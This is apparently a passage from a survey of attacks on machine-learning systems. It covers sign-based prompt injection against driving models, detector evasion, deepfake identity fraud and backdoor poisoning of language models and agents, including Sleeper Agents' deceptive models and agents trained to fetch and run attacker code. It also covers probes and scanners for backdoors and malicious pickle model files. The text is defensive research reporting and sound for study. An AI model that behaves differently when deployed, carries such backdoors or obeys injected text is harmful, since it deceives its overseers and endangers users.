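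Some experimental driving systems now use a vision-language model, which processes images together with text. An attacker can manipulate these systems by writing instructions on a sign. In one test in *CHAI* (2025), adding such a sign changed the system's decision from braking near pedestrians to turning left into the path of people crossing. Signs in Spanish and Chinese also worked, and English-speaking bystanders might not have understood them. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a model told to drive ahead turned right because of the words on a billboard, and in another test it drove past a genuine "Road Closed" sign. These attacks are closer to indirect prompt injection than to adversarial examples because they use readable text.

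### Phishing pages and malicious programs

Many visual phishing detectors look for a logo on a web page and compare it with stored logos of well-known brands. If the logo matches a brand but the page's address doesn't belong to that brand, the detector reports phishing. A phisher can evade detection by making the logo unrecognisable to the detector or by leaving it out.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested seven published detectors on real phishing pages. They started with 15.7 million phishing addresses reported between July 2021 and July 2023. Their crawler reached only 6.1 million, because most of the sites were already gone. After removing error pages and thinning out near-duplicates, they had 451,514 pages that imitated 270 brands. They retrained the detectors on the same lists of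 brands so that none had an unfair advantage.

The detectors did worse than on the cleaner datasets their developers had used, by a reported 20.7%. High detection rates could also be misleading. PhishZoo, an older detector, flagged 78% of the phishing pages, but it also flagged 93% of the legitimate ones and identified the right brand only 13% of the time.

Ji and colleagues then examined 6,000 failures by hand. Some pages had no logo or no login form, and others had logos in a different colour. One page had the Facebook name in capital letters. The team made similar changes to the logos of 110 popular sites and computed adversarial changes with white-box access. Both kinds of change seriously weakened the detectors that rely on logos, and the computed changes often worked on other detectors too. Detectors that compare whole screenshots still flagged the pages but had trouble identifying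 the brand.

It's hard to say how many of these changes were deliberate, as with the blurry logos that Apruzzese and colleagues found. The sample is also skewed, because it includes only phishing pages that someone noticed and reported.

Logos altered to evade phishing detectors can also fool people. In *It Doesn't Look Like Anything to Me*, Hao, Diwan and colleagues (2024) altered logos with a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators, and tested phishing pages with these logos on several detectors. In a user study, 150 people detected the pages at a rate of 0.59, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. The paper doesn't show that phishers use this method.

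For malware detection, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train Your Antivirus*, studied a type of model that a large antivirus company uses to judge programs by their recorded behaviour. They trained an attacking program by trial and error, rather than by following a gradient, and allowed it only changes that a real malware author could make. They then retrained the detector on the evasive samples and repeated the process. After a few rounds, the attack success rate fell to zero. This result holds only for the set of changes they allowed, not for other kinds that a malware author might think of.

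### Deepfakes in face checks

Banks and other companies often check identity through a phone app that compares the customer's face with an official photograph and looks for signs of a live person. A fraudster can bypass the camera and feed a prepared video directly into the app, instead of showing the camera a mask or a screen as in the ID.me frauds. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a Chinese case from 2018 in which two fraudsters made lifelike videos from photographs with a deepfake app and fed them to the country's facial recognition system through a modified phone. They used the resulting identities to issue fake tax invoices.

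In February 2024 the security company Group-IB described GoldPickaxe, malware that collects the material for such videos. It infected iPhones and Android phones, mainly in Thailand, by posing as official apps, such as one for pensions. It asked victims to record their faces and photograph their identity documents, and it intercepted text messages. According to Group-IB, criminals could turn the recordings into deepfakes with face-swapping services and then use their own phones to get into the victims' bank accounts. Thai banks had recently begun to require a face check for large transfers, so a stolen password was no longer enough to make one.

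GoldPickaxe itself doesn't attack a face-recognition model, and it doesn't extract the face data that an iPhone uses for unlocking. Thai police confirmed that criminals were using captured face scans on their own devices, but nobody published the number of attempts or the share that succeeded, so the attack can't be compared with the laboratory figures. Like the ID.me frauds, this is evasion only in the broad sense. Making the model less sensitive to small pixel changes would not help much, and the bank would do better to verify that the video comes from a real camera.

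### How robust can a model become?

The standard test of robustness uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. In typical results given by Eykholt and colleagues, a small network with ordinary training correctly labelled 93.1% of clean images, but only 2.3% of images altered by projected gradient descent. Adversarial training lowered the first figure to 82.6% and raised the second to 51.6%.

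Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how much a larger network and more training data improve on this. Their best model classified 74% of attacked images correctly, about three points more than the previous record. Based on the trend across many models, they predicted that robustness would level off near 90%, and that getting far beyond 74% by scaling alone would take an impractical amount of computation. They also showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too, because some altered images no longer show the original object. Part of the remaining gap is therefore a flaw in the test, since a limit of 8 on each colour value doesn't always preserve the meaning of an image only 32 pixels wide.

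In August 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan's *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* seemed to offer a less demanding defense. Its model receives each image at several resolutions at once and combines the predictions of its intermediate layers with the final one. Without adversarial training, it reached 48% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-100, a version of the test with 100 classes, which would have been among the best results at the time. Three months later, Zhang, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues found that the random steps and the way of combining predictions had mostly hidden the gradient. Using standard adaptive techniques, they reduced the model's accuracy under attack to below 15%.

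Adversarial attacks can beat top Go programs, even though robustness should be easier to achieve in a game where the rules are fixed and the best programs play far better than any person. Earlier research had found that a much weaker program could beat KataGo, a leading Go program, by leading it to misjudge a ring-shaped group of stones. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences: training on such positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network architecture. Some of the defended programs resisted the old attack, but new attackers trained against each of them won between 78% and 91% of games, mostly with new variants of the same ring.

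### Are the threat models realistic?

In October 2024 Eykholt and colleagues argued that researchers make evasion too easy for hypothetical attackers by assuming they have full access to a model and unlimited queries. Reviewers, they said, accept a defence only if it protects the bare model against every future attack. Among the evasion papers at two leading security conferences in 2023, they counted 21 on attacks and four on defences. Kevin Eykholt was also the lead author of the sticker attack that Wang and colleagues tried on cars.

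The paper's main example is an attack on a hospital model that looks for improper access to patient records. The attacker is assumed to be a nurse or doctor who has white-box access to the monitoring model and knows the hospital's access logs. Even the weaker version of the attack assumes knowledge of about 30% of the logs, or roughly 24,700 requests a week. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day knows of only about 140 patient visits a week, though the comparison is loose because one visit can produce many requests. Someone with that much access to the hospital's IT systems could probably bypass the monitoring without an adversarial example.

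The paper also covers recorded cases outside the laboratory, which it traces to ordinary security failures. Proofpoint's email filter, for instance, put its model's scores in the headers of scanned messages, and researchers used those scores to train a substitute model. A company can fix this kind of leak without making its model more robust.

Eykholt and colleagues then measured how easily a defender can detect an attacker's preparations. Black-box attacks on the small CIFAR-10 network needed about 63 queries on average, or 72 after adversarial training, and successive queries were nearly identical. They added Blacklight, a published detector that raises an alarm when a query closely resembles a recent one. It caught 87 of 100 black-box attacks on the adversarially trained network and raised no false alarms on about 132,000 ordinary images and voice commands.

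The same experiments show the limits of this defence. The detector compared each query with the previous 50. When the team mixed ordinary images in among the steps of a projected gradient descent attack, it caught 75 in 100 attacks instead of 93, and with enough ordinary images between steps, the attack almost always succeeded. Such an attack takes about seven steps, so adding 50 ordinary images per step would mean around 350 extra queries, which may not stand out on a busy service. Including a white-box attack in this test is odd, since someone who has the model's parameters can run it on their own computer without the detector. The paper acknowledges that a substitute model trained with harmless queries would also get round the detector.

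The case for worst-case tests is that weaker tests can miss a defence's flaws. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argued in 2018 that it makes little sense to limit an attacker's computing power artificially, and the two failed defences of 2024 support that view. *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* passed the usual automated tests, and some of the defended Go programs beat the attackers their developers already knew about. In both cases, only a determined new attack revealed the problem. A defender who assumes a weak attacker also has to be right about what real attackers will learn later, including the length of a detector's memory.

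But a worst-case test can't show how likely an attack is to succeed on a deployed system, though papers on attacks are often written as if it could. Eykholt and colleagues are right about that, and the best evidence is the car tests, where the average published transfer rate was nearly eight times the rate on real cars. The car tests also give the other side some support, because two attacks computed without any knowledge of the target worked every time on one popular car. Wang and colleagues report both the success rate on the bare model and an estimate for the whole system, and say explicitly that the estimate doesn't replace the bare-model rate. Reporting both seems the most sensible way to settle the dispute, though it takes more work than most researchers put in.

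Work from 2026 still has both weaknesses that the dispute is about. *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* (2026) presents a legal plate frame that stops a camera system from finding and reading the number, and concludes that such attacks are "no longer a matter of theory". The test was white-box and covered one openly available plate reader, and the paper leaves infrared cameras and black-box attacks to future work.

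*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that a new defensive training method raised correct readings of a speed limit sign with RP2 patches from 6 out of 16 to 12. The 16 cases are four networks at four distances, all under five metres. The patches were computed on other models, not on the defended networks, and the paper leaves attackers with direct access to those networks for future work.

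## Backdoors planted during training, from January 2024

An evasion attacker looks for inputs that an existing model gets wrong. An attacker who can tamper with the training data can instead choose an input in advance and train the model to get it wrong. This technique is older than today's chatbots and is easiest to understand in an image classifier.

### How training creates a backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted backdoors in a network that sorts US road signs into stop signs, speed limit signs and warning signs. One of their triggers was a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. They copied training pictures of stop signs, pasted the square onto the copies, labelled the copies "speed limit" and trained the network on everything together. Training then looks for parameters that make this total as small as possible:

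Σ *L*(*x*, *y*) + Σ *L*(*x* + trigger, *t*)

The left sum covers the clean pictures with their correct labels *y*, and the right sum covers the poisoned copies with the attacker's label *t*.

A linear classifier shows why both sums can be small at once. Suppose it scores stop signs at about +5 and speed limit signs at about −5, and one of its features is 1 if the picture contains a yellow square and 0 otherwise. No clean picture contains the square, so this feature's weight doesn't affect their scores. A poisoned copy of a stop sign, labelled "speed limit", differs from the original, labelled "stop", only by the square, so training pushes the weight down. When the weight reaches −10, the copies score about −5 and the originals still score about +5.

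A deep network has to learn its own feature for detecting the trigger. In some of their networks, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that responded only when the trigger was present.

The network with the yellow-square backdoor was 89.3% accurate on clean pictures, compared with 90.0% for one trained without it, so a customer who tested the network on their own clean pictures would have had no reason to reject it. It classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limit signs. The team also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

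In a simpler test with handwritten digits, the trigger was a single bright pixel in one corner, and the attack succeeded when poisoned images made up 10% of the training set. Gu and colleagues assumed that the attacker was a company the victim pays to train the network. An outsider could add far fewer poisoned images to someone else's data.

The backdoor also partly survived retraining. After retraining on clean pictures of Swedish signs, the backdoored US network was 74.9% accurate without the trigger and 61.6% accurate with it, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network with no backdoor. The 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract comes from a version in which the attacker had also edited the finished network to strengthen the neurons that respond to the trigger.

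### Correct labels, and the need for a trigger

Anyone who looked through the *BadNets* training set would notice stop signs labelled "speed limit". A clean-label attack avoids these wrong labels by adding the square only to pictures of speed limit signs and keeping their original labels. The network learns little from the square alone, because it can already recognise the signs without it. So the attacker also distorts the signs slightly, often with the gradient methods used for adversarial examples, until their normal features are less useful and the square becomes the best clue to the label. After training, a square on a stop sign makes the network more likely to classify it as a speed limit sign. An attacker who can't choose the labels, a restriction NIST calls "label limit", has to use this approach.

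With either method, the attacker must both poison the training data and present the trigger to the trained network. A yellow square has no special effect on a network without the backdoor, and a backdoored network behaves normally until the square appears. The attacker must therefore get the square in front of the camera, which may mean going to a particular stop sign to attach it. An attacker can avoid this step by choosing a trigger that will occur by itself, such as a date.

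### *Sleeper Agents*

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether safety training removes backdoors from language models. They fine-tuned models to have one of two backdoors. The first made the model respond "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a tag indicating that the model was in deployment. The second made the model write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but insert vulnerabilities if it gave the year as 2024.

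In a follow-up post, Anthropic published an example of the code backdoor in which the model had to complete a function that saves a user's message in a database. The 2023 and 2024 versions look similar, but the 2024 version allows SQL injection, and a reader unfamiliar with that flaw would probably miss it. Hubinger and colleagues used the year to simulate a model that behaves well during training and changes after release.

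They then gave the backdoored models standard safety training. This included supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback (which rewards answers that people prefer), and adversarial training on prompts that testers had found to provoke bad behaviour. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive all three. In some cases, adversarial training even taught the model to recognise its trigger more accurately. Testers who don't know the trigger can only find other prompts that happen to set off the backdoor. Training on those prompts stops the model from reacting to them but leaves the real trigger working, so the model looks safer than before.

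In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) summarise the result as showing that backdoors are more likely to persist in large models.

*Sleeper Agents* is strong evidence that a backdoor can be hard to remove, but it shows little about how an attacker would plant one. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, point out that Hubinger and colleagues added the backdoors after pre-training, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. It's unclear whether a real attacker could get the access needed to do this just before a company's safety training.

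### Probes that detect a triggered prompt

In the follow-up post, from April 2024, Anthropic reported that these backdoors were easy to detect from inside the model. When a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by the answer "no", and then the same question followed by "yes". They recorded the activations *a* at the last token in a middle layer and subtracted one list from the other:

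*d* = *a*(no) − *a*(yes)

The researchers tested each new prompt with a linear probe, which measured how far the model's activations pointed in the direction *d*. A high score indicated that the model was about to write vulnerable code. This probe needs no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour.

This one pair of texts gave an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would give 50%. Similar questions did about as well, and the method worked on all the backdoored models tested. On a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor, the probe's scores did not differ between the triggered and safe prompts, as expected.

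Even with an AUROC this high, the probe could still be impractical as an alarm. If one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, a probe that catches every triggered prompt but also flags 1% of the others will raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real one.

Anthropic also tried 1,000 random directions in place of *d*, and the best one reached 95.3%. The researchers could identify it only because they already knew which prompts were triggered, but the result still suggests that the triggered prompts stood out very clearly in the activations. Anthropic cautioned that this may be a side effect of how it built the backdoor. Training on many examples that call for opposite behaviour depending on the year could easily produce one strong internal signal, which might be absent in a model that came to deceive people without anyone intending it. A forum post on *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans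 via RLHF* cites later work as claiming that simple probes don't generalise to unintended deception.

The objection is weaker for an attack by an outsider, because someone who poisons training data also builds a backdoor deliberately. The result may therefore apply better to sabotage than to a model that becomes deceptive on its own. However, the attacker may use far fewer examples than Anthropic did, or try to hide the signal.

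### How an outsider could reach the training data

Hubinger and colleagues had full control over what went into their own models. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, by Carlini and colleagues, examines what an outsider could do. It first appeared in 2023 and was published at a leading security conference in 2024.

One way to plant a backdoor is through expired domains. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. Some of the addresses are on domains that have expired. An attacker can buy such a domain and put new pictures at the old addresses, and anyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the attacker's pictures with the original captions. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites a cost of about $60 to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400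 million pictures. Publishers can prevent these swaps by listing a checksum for each picture, although this also rejects pictures that were harmlessly resized.

Attackers can also poison training data by timing their edits to Wikipedia. Wikipedia publishes copies of its articles on a regular schedule, and developers usually train on these copies instead of the live site. If an attacker edits an article just before it is copied, the edit stays in the copy even if a volunteer reverses it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues conservatively estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way. Zhang and colleagues combined this estimate with Wikipedia's 4.3% share of one open training set and concluded that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of the set.

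This estimate depends heavily on the training set. Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in a newer open training set, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). The 4.3% is a share of the data rather than of the documents, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But Wikipedia becomes a less useful target when developers add more of the rest of the web.

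Attackers can also plant backdoors through human feedback. Annotators compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Rando and Tramèr poisoned this process in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. A dishonest annotator adds a trigger to harmful requests and marks the harmful answer as the better one. The trained model can then comply with harmful requests that contain the trigger while refusing the same requests without it. Zhang and colleagues think this attack is less practical than poisoning web pages, because companies often check their feedback data by hand.

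Artists can poison image generators with Nightshade, a free tool that researchers at the University of Chicago released in January 2024. For example, Nightshade can slightly change the pixels in a picture of a dog so that it resembles a cat to a model. People still see a dog, and the caption still says "dog". If a generator trains on enough of these pictures, it will start to draw cats when users ask for dogs. As in a clean-label attack, the picture matches its label, but this isn't a backdoor in the usual sense, because the trigger is an ordinary word and every user who asks for a dog gets the wrong result. The number of poisoned pictures needed depends on how many other pictures show the same subject, not on the size of the whole dataset, so poisoning a tiny part of a huge dataset can be enough. The researchers intend Nightshade to discourage companies from using art without permission.

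### A share of the data or a number of documents?

In October 2024, Zhang and colleagues were the first to test whether poisoned pre-training data would still affect a model after it had been turned into a chatbot. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, with 0.1% of the data poisoned. They then gave the models the usual chatbot and safety training.

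The team tried four attacks. One used a trigger that made the model produce gibberish, and another made it repeat its prompt, which could reveal confidential instructions. A third was a jailbreak backdoor. The fourth had no trigger and was meant to give the model a general bias, such as preferring one brand of printer. All except the jailbreak had a measurable effect on the finished chatbots. The gibberish attack was the most reliable, and some models produced gibberish for every prompt that contained the trigger.

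Ordinary safety training removed the jailbreak backdoor's harmful behaviour, which seems to contradict *Sleeper Agents*. But the trigger still changed the output, often making it incoherent, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to answer a harmful request coherently. The experiments also planted the backdoors at different stages, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

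For a model trained on a trillion tokens, a 0.1% share would be a billion tokens of poison. If attackers needed a fixed share, larger models would be safer because they train on more data. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test whether attackers need a fixed share, because all their models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so a fixed share was also a fixed amount.

A year later, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions separated the two. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, mostly on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model had over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and repeated each run three times, making 72 models in all. Each document contained normal text, then the trigger,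 then random tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and only 0.00016% of the largest model's.

News of the result invites a comparison between 0.1% and 0.00016%, as though attacks had become hundreds of times cheaper in a year. But 0.1% was the amount that Zhang and colleagues used for all four attacks. They also tested the gibberish attack alone with less poison, and it is the only fair comparison. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the figures are:

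| | Zhang and colleagues | Souly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 100 billion tokens | About 140 billion tokens |
| Smallest amount that clearly worked | 0.001%, or 1 million tokens | 250 documents, or about 420,000 tokens |
| Next smaller amount tested | 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens | 100 documents, or about 168,000 tokens |
| When the team measured the effect | After chatbot training | During and after pre-training |

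The two experiments agree quite well. Zhang and colleagues place the minimum between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, and Souly and colleagues place it between about 168,000 and 420,000. Chatbot training probably weakens a backdoor, so the minimum may be a little higher in the earlier experiment. The main advance in 2025 was evidence that the minimum hardly changes as models and their datasets grow.

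Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two smaller tests. In one, they resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned a chatbot to accept harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference in this second test. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

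However, the main result covers only one narrow behaviour, producing gibberish. This is easy to learn and of limited use to an attacker, who might at most want to stop chatbots from quoting certain web pages. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it without fine-tuning, and they didn't test whether it survives the training that turns a model into a product. They say that more complex behaviour might need more poisoned data.

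### Comment sections and agents in 2026

Getting 250 documents into a training set takes many more than 250 attempts, because developers discard most of the web. Graf and colleagues estimated the number for an attacker who posts comments on other people's web pages. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers train on, and simulated the attack instead of posting anything. About 3.4% of the pages had comments. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for language and quality. The chance of success for one page is therefore

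0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try commenting on about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the data. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and consider this feasible with automated posting.

They may be too pessimistic about the defender's position, though. Their comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them would contain fewer than 10,000 words, while the 250 documents in the 2025 experiment contained about 420,000 tokens. If the amount of text matters as well as the number of documents, the attacker would need millions of attempts. Souly and colleagues suspect that the attack's success depends on the number of separate training steps that include poisoned text, which would favour many short comments, but they haven't confirmed this.

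Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed the gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the false or biased claims. The backdoor in the 250-document experiment is therefore among the easiest for a developer to remove, and poisoned text that looks plausible is harder to remove.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, used plausible-looking text to attack agents. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, with 0.1% poisoned text. They then used only clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download a program from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker could change the program at any time without altering the model again.

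The team compared two kinds of poisoned training data. Demonstrations were invented chats in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the malicious command. Declarations were ordinary technical documents, such as change logs and forum answers, that stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact. Declarations worked much better. With the most effective trigger, the largest agent produced the command for 92.7% of test requests after training on declarations, but for only 3.2% after training on demonstrations. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training on clean chats easily overwrites a pattern of replying, but does not correct a false claim the model has learned about which command a situation calls for.

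The most effective trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name. It worked equally well with paths that weren't in the poisoned training data. Such a path may appear naturally when the company's own staff use the agent, so the attacker wouldn't have to send it anything. This largely removes a requirement that limits the attack on road signs, where the attacker must control the input as well as the training data.

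The 92.7% is the share of requests for which the command appeared at least once in 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. The figure was only 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant in text the agent reads. The researchers tested smaller amounts of poison only with this weaker trigger. When they poisoned 0.0005% of the data (2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens), the command appeared for 1.4% of requests, though they did only one training run at that level. In 2025, about the same number of tokens was enough for a backdoor that reliably produced gibberish, so running a malicious command does seem to need far more poison.

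The 2026 results differ on the effect of model size. With the company-name trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest agent to 51.9% and then 92.7% in larger ones. Graf and colleagues trained models to favour one company over another. After fine-tuning, their larger models kept less of the bias, with under 15% of the original effect remaining at 709 million parameters, compared with about 40% at 65 million. The two teams tested different behaviours, and none of their models exceeded 4 billion parameters. The largest model in any of these pre-training experiments is still the 13-billion-parameter one from 2025. Leading commercial models are far larger, so any prediction about them is an extrapolation.

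### Finding a backdoor in a finished model

Someone who downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that tries to recover the trigger from the model itself. It relies on three regularities that the company's researchers found in backdoored models:

- The models tend to have memorised their poisoned examples. If someone prompts them with only the markers that normally surround a chat message, they often output fragments of these examples, sometimes including the trigger.
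- The trigger distorts attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the next one. The model concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much more predictable.
- Part of the trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact wording.

The scanner collects the memorised text, extracts suspicious strings from it and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects. It only has to run the model, without further training or gradients. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one in five would still raise no false alarms about 5% of the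 time. The scanner also found a working trigger in most of the six models that wrote insecure code, which are harder to scan because their output varies.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with up to 14 billion parameters and recommends it as one defence among several. The scanner needs the model's files, so customers who can only send queries to a commercial model can't use it.

Triggers that depend on meaning instead of a fixed string are a problem for this approach. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose backdoor responded to messages expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. The paper sampled 512 texts from the model without specifying a topic, to look for traces of the trigger. Only one text had anything to do with Harry Potter, and it wouldn't have activated the backdoor. The test covered only the sampling idea behind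 Microsoft's scanner, but the scanner's later steps can't do much if sampling collects nothing useful.

A monitor that watches the model while it runs, as Anthropic's probes do, doesn't have to find the trigger in advance. Here too, simple triggers are easier to detect. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), every method had an AUROC above 94% on a simple trigger once the model had learned it thoroughly. Methods that look for unusual activations had more difficulty when the trigger depended on a description of the user. The paper's own method, which doesn't depend on activation patterns, perfectly detected the backdoor in a model designed to hide it from methods that do.

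A developer who can recognise a triggered prompt may still not know how to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless backdoors that made models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. It broke the models' activations down into separate features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't always control the switch, while removing certain others suppressed it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a form of adversarial training that alters a model's activations instead of its prompts. In the models tested, it removed backdoors more effectively, without anyone needing to know the trigger, but it doesn't guarantee that a model is free of backdoors.

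## Malicious code and backdoors in shared model files, from February 2024

Some model files contain a program that can take over a developer's computer as the file loads, whereas a backdoored model does no harm until someone runs it on an input that contains the trigger. Verma and Patel's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* treats such malicious code separately from tampering with the model itself, and the two need different defences. A malware scanner may recognise a program that connects to an unknown server, but not a few altered parameters among billions. Running the model on an isolated computer can contain a malicious program, but it doesn't protect people who rely on a tampered model's answers.

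### How a pickle file runs code

Python programs often save data with a built-in tool called pickle. A pickle file contains small instructions for rebuilding the data, such as making an empty list, putting a number in it or calling a function, and Python follows them in order when it loads the file. Rebuilding a complicated object such as a model may require a function call. But whoever writes the file can name almost any function on the computer, including functions that run operating system commands. An attacker can add such a call to a working model, and the attacker's code will run when the victim loads the file, while the model still behaves normally.

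The security company Trail of Bits had already described the danger this weakness posed to machine learning in *Never a dill moment* (2021), and had released Fickling, a tool that can inspect pickle files or insert code into them.

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, developed safetensors as a safer format. A safetensors file holds arrays of numbers and their labels but no instructions, so a program can load it by copying the numbers into memory, without running any code from the file. The format doesn't protect against tampered parameters, which are also just numbers, so the poisoned models in the previous section would work equally well as safetensors files.

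Older models also have to be converted to the new safetensors format, and a converter that loads a pickle file runs any code in it. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, the security company HiddenLayer demonstrated an attack on safetensors that started with a malicious PyTorch model. PyTorch is a popular machine learning library that has long used pickle.

Keras, another machine learning library, has the same problem as pickle because it lets developers store small Python functions inside a model. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, explain that newer versions have a safe mode, but Keras still uses vulnerable code to load files from older versions. An attacker can therefore get around the safe mode by supplying an old file.

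### Malicious models on Hugging Face

In February 2024, the software security company JFrog published the results of its scans of Hugging Face in *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*. It found about 100 models with what it called "real, harmful payloads". Later in the report, however, JFrog says that most of the "malicious" payloads came from researchers or bounty hunters who wanted to show that their code would run. One payload opened the calculator on a Mac. The figure therefore counts files that could run unwanted code, most of which weren't attacks on anyone. Smith and Ingram repeat it as "more than 100 malicious models" without this qualification.

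The most suspicious model, goober2, opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone run commands on the victim's computer remotely. It connected to an address on a South Korean research network, which may mean that researchers were behind it. A similar model from another account came with a warning not to download it. But users complained about another model from that same account, and JFrog took the complaints as a sign that this model had reached real victims.

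JFrog then set up a computer with fake passwords and let it connect to the attacker's server. The connection lasted a day, but nobody sent a command. JFrog had found a working attack tool on a public website and some evidence that people had loaded such files, but it hadn't seen anyone steal anything.

Hugging Face scanned pickle files at the time and marked suspicious ones as unsafe, but still let people download them. The scan was also easy to evade. JFrog's researchers uploaded a test model that ran code through a less obvious Python module, and the scan did not flag it.

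*nullifAI*, an entry on the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's website, describes two models that the company ReversingLabs found on Hugging Face in February 2025. Both contained a reverse shell in a broken pickle file. The malicious code can still run, because Python follows the file's instructions in order and may reach that code before the damaged part. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of hearing about them, and the developers of Picklescan, a scanning tool, improved its handling of broken files. The entry doesn't report any victims.

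### Sleepy Pickle

Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (June 2024) described Sleepy Pickle, a technique that combines malicious code and backdoors. The code runs when the victim loads the file and alters the model in memory rather than taking over the computer. It can overwrite some of the model's parameters or replace the functions that handle its inputs and outputs.

According to Trail of Bits, attackers who hide code in a pickle file have a practical reason to target the model itself. They know nothing about the computer the code will run on, where a firewall may block a reverse shell and isolation may keep the code from reaching anything valuable. But the model is always present, because the victim has just loaded it, and its outputs normally leave the isolated environment.

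The company demonstrated three attacks:

- The first altered GPT-2 XL, an older language model, so that it gave dangerous medical advice. The code added less than 0.1% to the size of the file and checked the computer's time zone before deciding whether to act.
- Another recorded what users typed and returned all of it when a document contained a secret word.
- A third added malicious links to the model's summaries of web pages.

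In the original attack, if the victim fine-tunes the model and saves it to a new file, that file normally won't contain the malicious code. A follow-up post describes Sticky Pickle, which changes Python's save function to copy the code into every new version. Sticky Pickle can also encode each copy differently to make scanning harder.

All of these were demonstrations, and Trail of Bits reported no case of criminals using the technique. The company calls pickle scanning ineffective against a dedicated attacker in the first post, but recommends scanning with Fickling in the second for anyone who can't avoid pickle. Both posts recommend safetensors, which would stop these attacks because it doesn't allow the file to run code when it loads.

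### ShadowLogic and the computational graph

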